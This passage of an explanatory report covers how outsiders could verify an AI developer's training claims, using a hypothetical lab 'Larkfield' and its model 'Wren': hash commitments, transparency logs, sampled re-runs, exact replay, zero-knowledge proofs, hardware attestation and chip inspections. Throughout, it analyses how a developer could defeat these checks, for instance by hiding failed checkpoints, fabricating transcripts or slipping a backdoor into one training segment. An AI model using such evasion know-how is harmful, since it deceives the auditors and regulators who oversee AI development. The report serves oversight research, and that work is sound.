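| 1 | The files of checkpoint 3, with the salt | h3 |
| 2 | h3 and h4 | h34 |
| 3 | h12 and h34 | h1234 |
| 4 | h1234 and h5678 | The root |

If the last result matches the published root, checkpoint 3 was in the tree. Larkfield would have to break the hash function to substitute another file. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven models from the sibling hashes.

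Doubling the number of checkpoints adds one sibling hash to the proof, so a proof for 36 checkpoints needs at most six. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only a 3 KB proof.

However, a proof for one checkpoint gives only a rough limit on how many others there are, based on the number of sibling hashes in the proof. Larkfield therefore has to publish the number of entries alongside the root.

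### Dates and append-only logs

A root on Larkfield's own website is poor evidence of when Larkfield made the commitment. An independent timestamping service can sign the root together with the current time, which proves that the commitment existed by then. But the timestamp doesn't show how much earlier Larkfield saved the checkpoint. Larkfield could save a checkpoint in March, audit it in April and timestamp it in May, so the registration should require a timestamped commitment within, say, an hour of saving.

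Larkfield can fix the order of its checkpoints by chaining their digests. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which each new digest covers the current weights, the latest batch of training data and the previous digest. Altering an early checkpoint would therefore change its digest and every later one. Larkfield has all the files and could still recompute the entire chain, so the chain protects only the entries that came before a digest that an outsider has kept.

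An append-only log run by someone else provides both the dates and the outside copy. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that verify a website's identity. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) traces it to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which issued such certificates. Issuers now record certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. The system covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*.

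*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard for these logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses Merkle trees to show that nobody has removed an entry. Suppose a reviewer saved the root, h1234, when Wren's log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies h5678, and the reviewer hashes the two together. If the result isn't the new root, someone has altered or removed one of the first four entries.

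A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to regulators and the other to the public. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to trust the operator until someone provides a defence against this. Google, which helped build a similar log for AI models, states that a public log rules out such attacks. That claim seems too strong unless readers compare the logs they are shown. Wren's reviewers could do this by each publishing the latest root they received.

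Certificate Transparency was designed with the expectation that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that wasn't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. A regulator could similarly refuse any model whose hash isn't in a log. Larkfield would then log the version of Wren that it releases, but it would have no reason under this rule to log the candidates that failed. A forged certificate is useful only if someone presents it to a browser, but Larkfield never has to present a failed candidate to anyone.

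### Commit first, then draw

An audit of checkpoints drawn at random would follow this order:

1. Larkfield commits to every checkpoint.
2. It publishes the root and the number of entries in the log.
3. A source outside its control produces random numbers, which determine the checkpoints that auditors will open.
4. Larkfield reveals those checkpoints, with their salts and sibling digests.
5. The auditors check the files against the root, then test them.

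Larkfield has to commit to its checkpoints before the draw that selects which ones the auditors will open, so that it can't clean up only those. The audit's questions also have to stay hidden until Larkfield commits. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who sees the test data before committing can build a model that behaves well only on that data. Larkfield's registration can still name the tools and the passing score, but the auditors would commit to their exact questions with a salted hash and reveal them after Larkfield's commitment.

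Calculating the random numbers from the root itself would let Larkfield manipulate the draw. Larkfield can't choose the root directly, but it can change one salt, recompute the root, look at the resulting draw and try again. If a draw had a 10% chance of missing every bad checkpoint, Larkfield would need about ten attempts on average to find one that missed them all.

### Spot checks in SciCheck

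Researchers have tested this procedure on small models, using segments of training instead of checkpoints. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) designed a system for scientists to check one another's training runs. The scientist training the model first posts a blueprint that fixes the data, the model's design and the settings. Training then proceeds in segments of 50 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. For every segment, the scientist saves the weights and optimiser state at the start, the list of training examples used, and the weights at the end.

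After each epoch, a full pass through the training data, the scientist hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and records the root on a shared ledger. The verifier then picks training segments at random, using a number that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The verifier reruns those segments and checks that the resulting weights are close to the committed ones.

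The scientist can then delete every segment that the verifier didn't draw. This reduced peak storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB for one model with about 300,000 weights, and by a factor of 5 to 17 across all the models. Larkfield could delete the states between its candidates in this way, but not the candidates themselves.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) saves storage by keeping evidence only at the ends of longer intervals of training steps. For Qwen3, an open language model, keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996. Each check then takes longer, because the verifier has to repeat up to 2,000 steps.

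The number of checks depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier draws k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

1 − (1 − s)^k

The formula is the same as for hidden selection, except that here more attempts help the reviewer. If 5% of the segments are false, a reviewer who checks 45 at random has a 90% chance of catching at least one.

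| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so 45 would be enough for a thousand segments or a million. But the number rises steeply as the share of falsified segments shrinks, and a developer may need to falsify very few.

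Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three types of model with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, drawing ten segments from each run. It rejected every run in which the scientist had corrupted the training data or reversed some of the adjustments to the weights. Fabricated runs, in which the scientist trained part of the way and invented the rest, were harder to catch:

| Share of the run fabricated | Fabricated runs accepted | Most the formula predicts |
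|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

The highest figure, 47%, came mostly from draws that happened to miss the fabricated part. The system wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type of model and none for the other two.

SciCheck also checks the statistics that the scientist reports from each step for odd patterns. These checks did little better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, because the cheating scientist had copied the statistics from real training. Nearly all the protection came from rerunning segments, which depends on the commitments. Rerunning ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model for comparison.

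The tests leave out some of the hardest parts. Nguyen and colleagues haven't yet built the ledger, and in their experiments the computer drew all the segments at the start. In real use, a scientist who learned the draws after each epoch could safely fabricate the rest of the run once the tenth and last segment had been drawn. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that any later segment could still be checked. Su and colleagues' system avoids the problem by drawing only after the provider has committed to the entire run.

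A scientist who altered just one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor (harmful behaviour that a particular input triggers), would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. SciCheck also doesn't yet link the segments to the finished model, so a scientist could commit to an honest run and submit a different model. To prevent this, the verifier would check that each segment ends with the weights that start the next one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. This requires only the hashes, so Larkfield could do it for all of Wren's training with little work.

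### Committing to many and revealing one

SciCheck's ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, so readers can see how many submissions failed. But scientists may try as many versions as they like in private before posting one. Most of Larkfield's failed candidates would belong to that private stage.

Logging the candidates doesn't by itself prevent a lab from selecting a checkpoint after seeing the results. Suppose Larkfield commits to all 36 reinforcement-learning checkpoints and later opens only the one that passed. It can show a valid Merkle proof and a timestamp from before the audit, so the reviewer may think Larkfield chose this checkpoint in advance. A fortune-teller could fake an election prediction the same way, without exploiting any weakness in MD5, by committing separately to every possible winner and opening only the right commitment.

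The remedy is to count the entries and make Larkfield account for each one before release. For Wren, the accounts would look like this:

| Entries | What happened | What Larkfield has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed the audit and released | The audit report, and a match with the released model |
| 19 | Failed the audit | All 19 reports, and what the engineers did next |
| 10 | Abandoned because of the faulty grader | The amendment that explains the change |
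| 6 | Too early in training for the planned audit | The rule in the registration that excludes them |
| 36 | Total | The same number as in the log |

The rules should also count an entry as a failed audit if Larkfield can't or won't open it. Otherwise Larkfield could avoid opening an awkward file by losing it or its salt, and the count would mean little. Auditors should also open some of the unaudited entries, since a hash doesn't show whether the file is a real model or a long string of zeros. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* has a similar rule that claimants in ownership disputes can't leave out failed tests.

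Even complete accounts cover only what Larkfield logged. To find undeclared checkpoints, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the log, such as records made by the chips. The reviewer can test how Larkfield made a checkpoint only by repeating some of the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, warns against assuming that a recorded model is trustworthy. It adds that no generally effective method exists for detecting a backdoor planted during training, even with access to the weights.

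### Signing and storing large models

Developers can already sign models and log the signatures with free software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The training software obtains a certificate that is tied to the developer's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. It then stores the signature and certificate in a public append-only log. Users who download the model can check that it is unchanged and that its signature is in the log.

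Google recommends signing models during training and checking the signature before every use, including when another training run starts from the model. If Larkfield followed this advice, each branch would have a recorded parent. The public log would show competitors how many checkpoints Larkfield saves and when, so Larkfield might prefer to keep the entries in a private log and publish only the root and the count.

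Transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024) explains that older signing tools suit AI models poorly because a model consists of many files that can total hundreds of gigabytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed a new signing library on a powerful server. Llama-3.1-8B (30 GB) took about a second and a half. Llama-3.1-405B (2,276 GB) took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing, which was slow because the files didn't fit in memory and the server had to read them from disk. Hashing a single 1 TB file took 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save it.

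If Wren were as large as the biggest of these models, hashing all 36 checkpoints would take one server about 19 hours. Including the optimiser state would take longer, since Adam, a common optimiser, stores two more numbers for every weight. Larkfield could split the work across several machines, and the computation needed would be trivial compared with training.

Persuading developers to sign anything has been harder. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has long let publishers sign their uploads by an older method, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models use it. No frontier developer is known to log its unreleased checkpoints. The closest practice is Anthropic's use of commit-and-reveal for security flaws. Its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in other people's software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark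 for AI capability* reports that in April 2026 the company published cryptographic commitments to the details of unpatched flaws and promised to reveal those details once the flaws were fixed.

Larkfield also has to keep the files, because auditors can't test a model using only its hash. Storing one 2,276 GB checkpoint costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices, so keeping all 36 might cost around $20,000 a year. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't cover candidates Anthropic discards, and outsiders can't check whether the company is keeping it.

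A proof of retention would let an auditor check that Larkfield still has its checkpoint files. In the simplest version, Larkfield divides each file into blocks and commits to them with a Merkle tree. Every few months, the auditor requests random blocks, and Larkfield returns them with their sibling digests. If Larkfield had lost or deleted 5% of the blocks, 45 requests would reveal the loss with 90% probability. The auditor sees a small part of the weights in this version, but more elaborate versions don't reveal any. These methods are well established in cryptography, though no AI developer is known to use them for its checkpoints.

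### From the audited checkpoint to the deployed model

The deployed model will often have a different hash from the one that passed the audit. Developers commonly compress a model before deploying it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and they may also train it a little further. Either step changes the hash completely, so a reviewer can't tell from the new hash how much the model has changed.

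If Larkfield compresses the model, it could log the compressed version as a separate entry, along with the program and settings that produced it. An auditor with access to both versions could repeat the compression and compare the hashes, if the program gives identical results each time. A match would show where the compressed model came from, but small changes to the weights can affect an audit, so the auditor should test the compressed version as well. If Larkfield tried several kinds of compression and kept whichever passed, each would count as another candidate. Further training creates a new checkpoint, which needs its own entry and its own audit.

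Users also need evidence that Larkfield is running the version it logged. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), protected hardware hashes the weights once at startup and attaches the digest to a signed statement about each answer, so anyone can compare the digest with the expected one. A developer without special hardware could use the method in *IMMACULATE* (2026), which starts with a commitment to the full, uncompressed model. Auditors send questions as if they were ordinary users, and after receiving the answers, they identify themselves and demand a proof that compares those answers with what the committed model would have produced. The developer has to store only about 1 KB for each token (a word or part of a word), even with the largest open models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks answers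 against a committed model.

All three are research proposals. The hardware scheme's signed statements include the system prompt, which a hash of the weights leaves out. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and it can change how Wren behaves without changing the weights.

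## Checking that a checkpoint came from the declared training run

A matching hash shows only that Larkfield hasn't altered a checkpoint since logging it. If Larkfield had secretly trained Wren on documents missing from its registration, every hash would still match. To check how Larkfield trained Wren, a reviewer needs a training transcript, which consists of the data, settings, random seeds and intermediate checkpoints that the developer says produced the model. The reviewer also needs a way to check that the transcript is true. Repeating all the training would work, but would take about as much compute as the original run.

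### Re-running samples of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes a check that takes less computation. The developer trains as usual, but saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples each step used. A verifier loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the recorded steps up to the next one, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The verifier does this for a sample of the intervals, starting with those in which the weights changed most, since a false record is likely to contain large changes.

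Jia and colleagues had two other uses in mind, showing who trained a stolen model and checking work that a model's owner had sent to outside machines. In both cases the cheater wants to avoid paying for training, so the check only has to make cheating cost at least as much as honest work. If Larkfield cheated, it would be to hide something, and it might be willing to spend more than an honest run costs.

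A re-run rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026). The verifier therefore has to accept any result within some tolerance.

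The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to reject false transcripts. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer could use little computation to get a false transcript accepted, by exploiting the tolerance and the verifier's reliance on a sample. The team, which included several of the method's inventors, concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version until researchers understand better how deep learning works.

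### Tying a model to its training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method, Proof-of-Training-Data, for verifying exactly which data produced a model. The verifier applies tests that need little compute to every segment of training between two checkpoints, then re-runs the segments that look suspicious.

It starts with a rule for the random seed:

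seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. A verifier who has the hashes of the data can recompute both.

This rule prevents a developer from choosing examples to suit weights it has already reached, and so inventing a second training history that ends in the same model. Changing one character of one document reshuffles the whole training order, so the developer has to choose the data before it knows the weights. The starting weights also have to match the seed, so the developer can't present a secretly trained model as a fresh initialization.

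The cheap tests rely on memorisation. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, which Choi and colleagues measure with this score:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose that at Wren's sixth checkpoint the average loss on unseen text is 3.20 and the loss on a certain document is 3.05. The document's score is the difference, 0.15. If its score at the fifth checkpoint was only 0.02, Wren probably trained on the document between the fifth and sixth checkpoints. In the experiments, scores were highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the data, and then fell.

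The verifier tests whether the data came in the declared order by sampling documents from a segment and counting how many of their scores rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. About half would do so by chance, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 would is about 0.2%.

A similar comparison puts an upper limit on how much declared data the developer could have skipped. The verifier finds the rise in score that 10% of unseen documents fall below. About 10% of skipped documents should fall below it too, so if only 4% of the segment's documents do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

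To detect extra data, the verifier looks at how far the weights moved in each segment, since extra training tends to move them further. Memorisation can't reveal this data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Finally, the verifier re-runs every segment that failed a test, along with a few chosen at random.

Choi and colleagues tested all this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

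- **Joining two runs.** At the join, the weights jumped and the model's memory of earlier data vanished. Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump didn't help, because the invented checkpoints had memorised nothing.
- **Skipping data.** They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. Using 1% samples, the test consistently told even small omissions from honest training.
- **Adding data.** They added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from a collection of computer code. Memorisation scores didn't change, but the weights moved noticeably further.

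They also measured memorisation in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Memorisation was clearer in the larger models. In the smallest model it weakened late in training, but at 1 billion weights it was still clear at the end. This is encouraging for larger models, although frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the largest of these.

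The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training. They need four loss calculations for every hundred documents in the training data, and each takes about a third of the computation needed to train on a document. Re-running one of the 18 segments in GPT-2's training would add another 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge serious gaps in the method. It can't detect small additions of data, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, and they have no proof that it withstands every attack. The verifier must also have access to the developer's data, weights and code.

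### Four billion honest runs

Hidden selection would still be possible even if these tests were perfect. Choi and colleagues include the number r so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. Each value produces a different model, because the starting weights and data order change, and each model would have a true transcript.

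Larkfield could train twenty models with r set to 1, 2, 3 and so on, audit them all in private, and hand over the transcript of one that passed. A verifier who repeated every step of that run would find nothing wrong. If all twenty models were unsound and the audit missed 10% of unsound models, Larkfield would still have an 88% chance of a false pass. Only the cost of training limits the number of attempts, and that cost is much lower for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

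Larkfield could register r before training. If it registers r = 7, a transcript with r = 12 comes from another run. But Larkfield could train all twenty models before registering, then register the value that worked and repeat that run as if it were new.

Drawing r from public randomness prevents this:

1. Larkfield logs a commitment to its data, code and settings, and states how many runs it will make with them.
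2. A source outside its control then publishes a random number.
3. Larkfield uses that number as r. If it has declared two runs, it adds a 1 or a 2 to the end to get a different seed for each.
4. The verifier recomputes the seeds and checks them against the transcripts.

Larkfield can't have trained the declared runs in advance, because r didn't exist yet. The commitment has to come before the draw, because otherwise Larkfield could add a space to one document to get a new seed, and repeat this until a model passed. Larkfield could still train other models in secret, but to release one it would have to file another registration and wait for another number, and anyone could count the registrations.

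On ordinary hardware, rounding differences make two runs with the same seed gradually diverge, so Larkfield could also repeat a declared run several times and keep the result it liked best. Each repetition would have a true transcript. To rule out this kind of selection, Larkfield would need training software that always produces the same weights from the same seed.

The seed rule also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues exclude it because the training data are the model's own attempts at tasks, which don't exist until training starts. The method therefore doesn't cover any of Wren's 36 reinforcement-learning checkpoints, including the twenty that Larkfield audited. The rule does extend to datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each, so it would suit Wren's earlier fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, Larkfield could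 at least commit to the tasks and the grader before a public draw, but this is untested, and the memorisation tests might not work there.

### Replaying training exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the rounding problem by fixing the order of every addition, so that very different chips produce identical results. They used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash. Nobody could replay the whole run on one machine, so they plan to have many volunteers check a few steps each.

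Exact replay leaves no tolerance for a cheat to exploit, so if Gensyn had slipped one undeclared document into a step, anyone who replayed that step would notice. But training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable model, and it does worse on most benchmarks. Gensyn also published all the data and a checkpoint for every hundred steps, which no frontier developer is likely to do.

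*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires exact results only on matching hardware and software. The system is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model and want to check that the provider did the agreed work. For Wren, Larkfield would be the provider and an outside auditor would take the customer's place. The system uses LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

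The provider and the auditor first agree on the data and settings. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step and saves the full training state every few steps, then seals the records when training ends. The auditor then picks steps at random to check. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and repeats the training from there, and the result must match exactly. SciCheck, described earlier, also picks its checks at random, but it accepts small differences in the weights.

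Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by concentrating them on unusual training steps. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their recorded changes in loss and weights are, and uses about four-fifths of the checks on the top 15%. The other checks are used on steps drawn from all the remaining ones.

The main test used a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for 100 steps, with three planted falsehoods. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted seven, and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported that the weights didn't change. It stopped there, so it never checked a skipped update that was also among the ten. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. In separate tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, all 29 audits of an honest run passed, and all nine audits of falsified runs ended in rejection.

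Ten checks can easily miss falsified steps in a longer run. When the auditor picks ten of 200 steps uniformly at random, the chance of picking at least one falsified step is 5% if one step was falsified, 23% if five were and 41% if ten were. The auditor also replays the steps leading up to each one picked, so the actual chance of detection can be higher.

Aiming helped find steps where the provider had used the wrong learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but not steps where it had skipped the update. In six 200-step runs, three for each kind of cheating, the top 15% contained 9 of 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, aiming cut audit time by 49% when five steps had the wrong learning rate and by 67% when ten did, but increased it by 38% when five updates were skipped. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing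 which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The provider also writes the records used to aim the checks, so a dishonest one could make its false steps look ordinary.

The system slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with a greater slowdown for longer texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from making the results exactly repeatable, while hashing and record-keeping added less than 1%. On a model with 14 billion weights, Xia and colleagues replayed 300 steps and matched every one, but they didn't run a full audit. The auditor sees the weights and training data for every interval it checks, and a pass doesn't verify the other intervals.

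### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation gave a stated result without seeing the private inputs. Larkfield could in principle use one to prove that it trained Wren on the committed data, without showing anyone the data or the weights. The verifier would have to trust the cryptography and check that the proof described the right calculation, but wouldn't have to trust Larkfield or a chip maker.

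Such proofs are still far too slow for frontier training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a faster one, VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, it would take 234 days to prove as many steps as there were in Open-1B's training, and ordinary training steps are harder to prove than LoRA steps. Existing systems also use simplified arithmetic without the GPU's rounding, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that ran.

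Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could make such proofs practical. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure, then hash intermediate results as training runs. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a run. An auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working version could be ready in about three years.

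Nobody has built this system, and the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. Most of the estimated overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable, which the paper puts at 1.6–8.2% based on a model with 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues measured 13–50% at the same size, so the true overhead must depend heavily on the software and the length of the texts. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, which are common at the frontier.

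Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving something much narrower. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the checkpoint gets on them. The calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations on texts of 512 tokens, and a complete proof would take longer.

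This method doesn't show how the developer trained the model, despite the "proof of training" in the paper's title. Larkfield could still use it to prove, without revealing the weights, that Wren refuses dangerous requests, and it couldn't adjust Wren to questions it hadn't seen. But Larkfield could prove Wren's score just as easily if it had trained twenty models and chosen Wren from among them.

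### Training inside protected hardware

The protected hardware described earlier certifies a program by signing a hash of the software loaded at launch, a process called attestation. Anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to produce a signed statement that certain data and settings produced a certain model. The statement contains only hashes, so the data and weights can stay secret.

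Training data is often too large for protected memory and has to stay on an ordinary disk, where a dishonest owner could swap one document for another. The system therefore hashes each document, together with its position in the dataset, when training reads it. It combines the hashes so that the result doesn't depend on the reading order, which lets training draw documents at random.

On a single GPU, this added between 0.014% and 5.6% to the time needed to train GPT-2, depending on whether the data fitted in protected memory. For fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights, it added at most 2.3%. These figures don't include the overhead of running the hardware in its secure mode. *Crypto x AI* puts that overhead at under 7% for an 8-billion-weight model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-weight one, but those figures are for using a model, and the overhead for training may differ.

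Most protected environments are in ordinary processors, not GPUs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. In its design, a small protected core sends the heavy work to an unprotected GPU and recomputes random parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another system for fine-tuning, which Xia and colleagues classify as combining protected hardware with sampled re-runs.

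All these systems depend on the chip makers. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel and NVIDIA, and assume that nobody physically tampers with the machines. That assumption is reasonable for a customer renting computers from a large cloud company, but less so if Larkfield trains Wren in its own building and has a reason to cheat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that countries negotiating a treaty may not accept proof that relies on a few firms' secret designs.

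Frontier training also uses thousands of GPUs at once. Current hardware can encrypt the links between the GPUs in one system, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. Attestation may still be the easiest of these methods to extend to reinforcement learning, because hardware can certify a program before its training data exists, but none of these papers tests this.

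| Method | What the verifier must trust | What stays confidential | Largest model tested | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data (Choi and colleagues) | Statistical tests with no proof of robustness | Nothing from the verifier | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus re-runs |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | That volunteers replay enough steps | Nothing | 1.6 billion | Training about 5 times slower |
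| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | That the sample is large enough | Everything outside the checked intervals | 7 billion (14 billion for replay alone) | Training 13–50% slower, plus the audit |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | The cryptography | Weights and data | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The cryptography | Weights and training data | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |
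| Attestation (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Chip makers, and no physical tampering | Weights and data | 8 billion | Up to 5.6%, plus the cost of secure mode |

No frontier developer is known to use any of these methods to show outsiders how it trained a model.

### Ancestors and siblings

Suppose Larkfield could prove every step of Wren's training. Reviewers would know the starting point, data and settings that produced the released model. They would also have the intermediate checkpoints, some of which had failed their audits.

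Suppose Wren is the last checkpoint of the branch that started halfway along the line with the repaired grader. Its ancestors in reinforcement learning are the first four checkpoints of the second run, the first three of the repaired line and the first four of the final branch. With Wren itself, that makes 12 of the 36 checkpoints. Six of these ancestors had failed an audit. The transcript wouldn't record the audits, but an auditor with the weights could repeat them and find the problem. The other 13 failures are on training lines that didn't lead to Wren, so even a complete and accurate transcript of Wren wouldn't contain them.

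Donaghy and colleagues, too, discarded an earlier run of Open-1B, in which the adjustments to the model began to grow slowly after about 25,000 steps. They traced this to a fault in their software, fixed it, and changed the model's design as a precaution. The published hashes let anyone verify the released run bit for bit, but readers know about the earlier run only because the paper describes it.

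## Finding runs and branches that were never declared

Gensyn voluntarily disclosed its abandoned runs, but Larkfield might not, so reviewers of Wren need a way to find out what is missing from its list.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared activity for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's declarations are correct, and separately that they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to the computing behind large AI models. An inspector first checks that a company has described each declared use of its chips accurately and that each use follows the rules. The inspector then looks for undeclared uses, on either declared or hidden chips. A company that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so strong proof about declared runs is of little use if nobody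 looks for undeclared ones.

Reviewers could look for traces of an undeclared branch on the chips, in the total amount of computing, in Larkfield's internal records, or in what its staff know.

### Chips that record their own work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips themselves should store evidence of training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme is meant for governments that want to enforce rules on very large training runs, and it works like this:

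1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy usually holds a small part of it.
2. The chip stores a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. The developer keeps the copy itself.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of who owns each one. They check the chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
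4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching copy and the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat part of that run and check that it leads to nearly the same weights.

The copies have to be made at random moments, or the developer could load harmless weights just before a scheduled one. Physical inspection is needed because a well-funded developer could probably defeat the security of a chip in its own building, but would struggle to do so without leaving marks. Baker and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on security features alone. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel.

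For Wren, reviewers would add a rule that every transcript must belong to a run already in Larkfield's log. If an inspector found a copy from a secret branch, Larkfield would have no valid transcript for it.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Shavit calculates s, the number to inspect in each period, in two steps:

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

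The terms are:

- H: the number of arithmetic operations in the run
- a: the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T: the length of the run in days
- C: the number of chips the developer owns
- f: the average number of copies each chip makes per day
- Tₘ: the length of an inspection period in days
- p: the chance of detection that the inspectors want
- q: the chance that one random inspection finds a copy from the run

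One row of Shavit's table concerns a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations by a developer with 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so spreading the run over a year would take 314 chips, or 0.314% of the developer's total. A chip makes a copy every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of making at least one in a 30-day period. The chance that a single inspection succeeds, q, is therefore 0.314% × 95%, or 0.298%. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the inspectors need ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections over the year, which is about 63 in each 30-day period. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could do all 771 inspections.

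Smaller runs are harder to find. The same developer could complete a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ operations) in a year on just ten chips, so finding it would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

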